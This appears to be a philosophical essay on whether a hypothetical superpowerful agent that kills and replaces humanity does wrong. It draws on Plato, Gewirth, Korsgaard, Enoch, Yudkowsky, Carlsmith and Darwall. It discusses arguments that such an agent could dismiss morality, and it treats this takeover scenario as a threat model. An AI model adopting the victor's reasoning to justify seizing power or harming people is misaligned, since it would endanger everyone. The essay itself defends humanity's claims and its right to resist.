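Socrates's last argument is that anything with a function has a virtue that enables it to perform that function well, as sight enables the eye to see. The soul's functions include deliberating, commanding and living. He takes its virtue to be justice and concludes that the just person lives well and is happy. But this relies on Thrasymachus's concession that justice is the soul's virtue, which he made only after the doubtful argument about musicians. If the virtue of a deliberating mind is whatever makes it deliberate well, the victor probably has it, since it outplanned every rival.

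Socrates is not satisfied either. He compares himself to a greedy guest who snatches at each dish as it goes round, and admits that he still does not know what justice is.

### Callicles and the ring of Gyges

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles offers a standard that the victor seems to meet. He says weak people invented the ordinary rules of justice to restrain their betters. He argues that by nature it is just for the superior to rule the inferior and have more, and he cites animals and states at war as evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars think Thrasymachus held this view too.

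Socrates points out that ordinary people are together stronger than the gifted few, as Callicles himself has complained. If strength confers the right to rule, the many are entitled to impose their laws. Callicles then has to explain that by the "superior" people who should rule, he means the intelligent and brave. Socrates' argument would not work against a future agent stronger than any crowd. But Callicles has revealed that he never admired strength alone. A strong agent can lack courage, and an agent that nothing can hurt has little opportunity to show any.

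Callicles' appeal to nature is also weak. A follower of Hume will say that facts about what animals do cannot by themselves show what anyone ought to do. Socrates instead disputes the facts, saying that friendship and order hold heaven and earth together. Hume's objection is safer against a victor powerful enough to change that order, because it holds whatever the facts are.

Glaucon, Plato's brother, restates the challenge in Book II of the *Republic* with the story of the ring of Gyges. A shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible, and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon suggests that anyone would do the same. On his account, people agreed to be just because they feared suffering injustice more than they hoped to gain by committing it, and the ring removes that fear. The victor doesn't need the ring, because nobody could punish it even if they saw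 what it did.

Plato eventually answers that injustice is a disorder of the soul, and that a tyrant is a slave to his own cravings and the unhappiest of men. This may be true of human tyrants, but a powerful future agent might have no cravings that conflict with its reason.

Glaucon wants to know how justice benefits the just person. H. A. Prichard argued in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912) that showing us how an act would benefit us can make us want to do it but cannot show that we ought to. If he is right, the victor may be acting wrongly even if justice would never benefit it.

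### Can acting commit an agent to morality?

Suppose again that the victor painlessly kills and replaces us, but this time we are asleep, and the sphere-loving beings who replace us are only about as happy as we were. Nobody is left to grieve, and the universe contains as much happiness as before.

Some philosophers think that the victor has already committed itself to condemning this, simply by being an agent. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Alan Gewirth argued roughly as follows, from the point of view of anyone who acts:

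1. I act for some purpose, which I regard as good.
2. I can't pursue any purpose without freedom and some degree of well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them, and hold that others ought not to take them away.
4. My reason for claiming this right is just that I have purposes.
5. So I must accept that everyone else who has purposes has the same right.

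If Gewirth's argument works, a powerful agent that kills us contradicts itself and wrongs each of us separately. He thought that beings with only some of an agent's abilities have rights in proportion to those abilities, so babies and hens would get some protection too.

The third step is the doubtful one. A chess player needs to protect her king, but she doesn't think her opponent is wrong to attack it. The victor could likewise value its freedom and fight for it without thinking that anyone who took that freedom away would *wrong* it. If the victor never claims a right, consistency does not require it to grant us one. Bernard Williams made an objection of this kind in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985).

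In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard starts from the fact that reflective creatures can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. They answer by appealing to how they see themselves, for instance as a mother or a citizen. A person needs some such identity because she is a reflective creature who must have reasons to act. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who values any of her identities must also value her own humanity. Korsgaard then argues that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so a person cannot treat her own humanity as a source of reasons and dismiss everyone else's.

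The critic will ask why reasons have to be public. A man's toothache gives him a reason to see a dentist. His neighbour can understand this and still deny that *she* has a reason to drive him there. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard adds that to act is to make oneself into a unified agent, and that bad actions do this badly. She draws on Plato, and the victor with a single aim is as much a problem for her account as it was for Socrates.

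In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) attacks the whole approach. He imagines someone who is told that every agent must have a certain aim, and who replies that he would be happy to be a "shmagent", a creature very like an agent but without that aim. Chess players must follow the rules of chess, but someone who prefers to move the pieces in another way needs a reason to play chess instead, and the rules don't supply one. Similarly, Enoch thinks the victor would need a reason to be an agent.

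The philosopher Matthew Silverstein replies that there is no standpoint outside agency from which anyone could ask for such a reason. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that agency could give agents reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. The same seems true in other cases, such as that of a woman who had no good reason to become a mother but still has a strong reason to feed her child.

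These replies help against the victor only if it is an agent in the relevant sense. It certainly has aims and chooses effective means to them, or it would not have won. If agency involves nothing more, the victor can't avoid being an agent, but this implies only that it should be consistent and choose means that work, which it could do while killing everyone. If agency also involves treating other people's purposes as reasons, it does lead to morality, but the victor may never have been an agent of that kind, since winning a galaxy does not seem to require it.

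Even a sound version of Gewirth's argument might not persuade the victor. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick imagines proving to an immoral man that he cannot be both immoral and consistent. The man replies that he would rather give up consistency. If the victor gave the same reply, the argument would have shown that the victor was inconsistent without changing its behavior.

### Judging by what we care about

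In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that no argument would persuade every possible mind. He reasons that a mind is a physical system, and that for any system that accepts an argument, there could be another that rejects it. This applies to arithmetic as well as ethics. Someone could build a calculator that answers 5 when asked for 2 + 2, but nobody would doubt that 2 + 2 = 4 because of it.

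Yudkowsky still thinks that murder is wrong. According to *The Meaning of Right* (2008), the word "right" refers to the things we care about, such as life, happiness and fairness, as we would understand them after careful thought. Because it refers to those things themselves, murder would not become right if a pill made everyone enjoy it. *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) illustrates this with creatures who devote their lives to piling up pebbles and go to war over which heaps are correct. They approve only of heaps with a prime number of pebbles, though they never put it this way. A human mathematician could work out which heaps they would accept without wanting to build one. Similarly, the victor could work out what is right without wanting to do it.

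In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), Carlsmith discusses a story by Yudkowsky in which humans meet aliens who eat their own conscious children and approve of this on reflection. In the story, our word "good" translates into the aliens' language as "to eat children". If Yudkowsky is right about moral words, this is a bad translation, and the aliens are talking about something else rather than disagreeing with us about what is good.

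So we can truthfully say that replacing us is wrong, whatever the victor thinks. We can also object to things Gewirth's argument doesn't cover. People care about babies and hens for their own sake, and many would rather see joyful creatures than perfect spheres in a lifeless galaxy. They can condemn what the victor does because of these concerns, without claiming that it has made the universe worse.

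The commentator may object that this just sets our word against the victor's. The victor's creatures might well praise what it did, perhaps with a word that means "spherical", but this would not contradict us, just as calling a plank long does not contradict calling it heavy. Yudkowsky's account also doesn't make right depend on might, because our values would be the same if we were the weakest creatures in the galaxy.

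People have judged even God by human standards. Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, quotes C. S. Lewis, a Christian who asked after his wife's death what reason we have to believe that God is good "by any standard we can conceive". Nielsen also suspects that friendliness and hostility are parochial notions that come from our evolutionary history and that an amoeba would not share. Yudkowsky can accept this, since he never expected an amoeba, or the victor, to agree with him. But he also has to accept that the victor has no reason to listen to him unless it happens to care about some of the same things.

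### Why trust other people's values?

Yudkowsky is Carlsmith's main example of what he calls deep atheism. A shallow atheist only denies that a good God made the world, while a deep atheist also refuses to assume that nature, or intelligence by itself, tends towards anything good. Goodness has to come from what somebody cares about, and human beings came to care about things through natural processes that don't care about anything. In a later essay, Carlsmith adds that people with this outlook can recognise that bad things are "just bad" without needing to find them sacred or profound, so they would not have to look for a hidden meaning in our extinction.

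Yudkowsky trusts human values, at least compared with the alternatives. Carlsmith quotes his claim that a future not shaped by them "will contain almost nothing of worth". In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why Yudkowsky's distrust of the alternatives should not extend to human values too.

Yudkowsky thinks value is fragile. An agent that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with one wonderful experience, repeated forever. Aims that agree in everyday life can lead to very different outcomes when a powerful agent pursues them as far as possible. Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares such aims to train lines that share track near San Francisco and then end on opposite sides of the map. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible and someone who wants as little suffering as possible will both give money to hospitals. But if they could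 rearrange a galaxy, the first would fill it with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty.

People's values often differ. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with perfect experiences inside a machine, cut off from reality. Yudkowsky thinks either would destroy nearly everything of value. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families. If small differences in values are fatal, each person should dread everyone else's victory almost as much as the paperclip maximiser's. They might even dread their own future self, who could want something slightly different after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, but he thinks several of Yudkowsky's assumptions push towards it.

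How worrying this is depends on how far people's agreement extends. Suppose, for illustration, that two people's valuations of possible futures are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. If the first person picks a future that is 6 standard deviations above average by her values, its expected value by the second person's is

0.9 × 6 = 5.4

standard deviations above average, and he should be delighted that she won. But suppose the correlation holds only for ordinary futures and disappears among the extreme ones. Then he should expect her choice to be no better, by his values, than an extreme future picked at random. Carlsmith says that we need to know much more about when and why the correlation would fail. He also reports Katja Grace's objection that a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet computer programs trained to imitate faces almost never leave out the nose.

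One reader objected that the argument would make ordinary population growth a disaster. Every generation adds people who don't share our exact values and who reduce our share of power, but they don't usually make our lives worse. This is a strong objection to fearing everyone whose values differ from ours, but a weaker one to fearing a single ruler, because population growth doesn't give any one person control over everyone else.

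Carlsmith suggests that much of the problem is about the balance of power. People have never wanted exactly the same things, and they can live together partly because laws, rivals and institutions limit each person's power. He thinks many people would make far better dictators than a paperclip maximiser, but he is wary of judging anyone by what they would do as dictator. Dividing power is not enough, though, because staple maximisers and thumbtack maximisers might share a galaxy peacefully after killing everyone else in it.

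People disagree about whether it would be bad for other beings to replace humanity. Another reader pointed out that the Neanderthals have disappeared, and doubted that this shows the world took a much less valuable course. This reader cares whether there are still beings who want to increase welfare and are able to. Someone who thinks this way might not mind our replacement if the victor's creatures were kind and capable enough. So anyone who condemns replacement by appealing to what "we" care about has to say who "we" includes, and she isn't speaking for humanity if she counts only the people who agree with her.

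Still, a Neanderthal whom one of our ancestors murdered had a complaint against his murderer, however well history turned out.

### What the victor owes us

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Stephen Darwall imagines a man standing on your foot. You could point out that you are in pain and that he is well placed to end it, which would be a reason for anyone who could help to do so. Or you could demand that he get off because it is your foot and he has no business standing on it. When you make this demand, you assume that you have the authority to make it and that he is answerable to you.

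You can demand that someone stop hurting you whether or not the world would be better without your pain. If wronging someone means violating a demand she has the authority to make, then the victor can wrong people even if no universe is better than another. Each person it killed could have demanded that it let her live. The new creatures' happiness does not remove her complaint, just as a thief who gives your car to somebody who enjoys it more still owes you a car. If the victor had left us alone, the new creatures would never have existed, so they could not have complained.

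Darwall also distinguishes authority from power, as Leibniz did against Hobbes. To claim that people owe you obedience, and deserve blame for refusing, is to treat them as responsible agents who can recognise an obligation and hold themselves to it. Darwall thinks that anyone who treats people this way is committed to granting them some authority to make demands in return. If he is right, a victor that says we ought to obey it *because* it is the strongest undermines its own claim, since its strength could explain why we obey but not why we would be at fault for refusing.

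But the victor may never say anything of the kind. It can kill us in our sleep without giving an order, much as a farmer slaughters pigs without telling them they have a duty to die. An agent that makes no demands on us does not contradict itself by ignoring ours. Darwall can insist that we have the authority to make demands anyway. But he thinks authority, accountability and valid demands can be explained only in terms of one another, so it is unclear what he could say to an agent that has no use for any of them.

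A further difficulty is that the most alien victor might be the hardest to blame. On Darwall's account, people can be answerable only if they can recognise what others may demand of them and act accordingly, which is why we don't resent an avalanche. The victor might predict exactly which acts would make us indignant, and still be unable to see our indignation as more than a fact about human behaviour. In that case it would harm us terribly without wronging us.

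Babies and hens cannot make demands, so somebody else would have to make demands for them. In the lifeless galaxy, the victor has nobody to owe anything to, so Darwall's approach gives no ground for complaint about the spheres. A person who wants to condemn the spheres has to appeal to what she cares about instead.

### Resisting without persuading

The victor will probably ignore all of this, but people are entitled to defend themselves against attackers who will not listen. Carlsmith and Nielsen both discuss Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears and trusted them not to hurt him, until one killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Nobody could have reasoned with the bear, and nobody thinks it acted immorally. Treadwell would still have been right to defend himself. So we are entitled to resist the victor even if it is too alien to be a wrongdoer.

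We may not need to show that resistance is best for the universe, either. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and using her organs. Many people think she may fight him off, even if they think one death is a better outcome than five. If they are right, we could be justified in resisting replacement even if cosmic goodness made sense and the victor's new creatures were better than us. A strict consequentialist would deny this, but would also have to say that the visitor should not resist the surgeon.

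A right to resist does not justify every means of resisting. Shooting an attacking bear harms only the bear, but blowing up an inhabited moon to delay the victor for an hour kills people with as much claim to live as the person resisting. Deep atheism can also tempt people to seek power, because someone who trusts nobody else's values may decide that he has to rule the galaxy himself. Carlsmith argues that good people need enough power to protect what they value, but do not need to become dictators.

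People who want to resist the victor have to defend their methods to one another, and human beings, unlike the victor, often listen. They care about many of the same things, and every day they make demands on each other and expect an answer. Even the reader untroubled by the fate of the Neanderthals could agree that the victor had no right to kill people who wanted to live. That reader could give up his own place to make room for the victor's creatures, but not his neighbour's.
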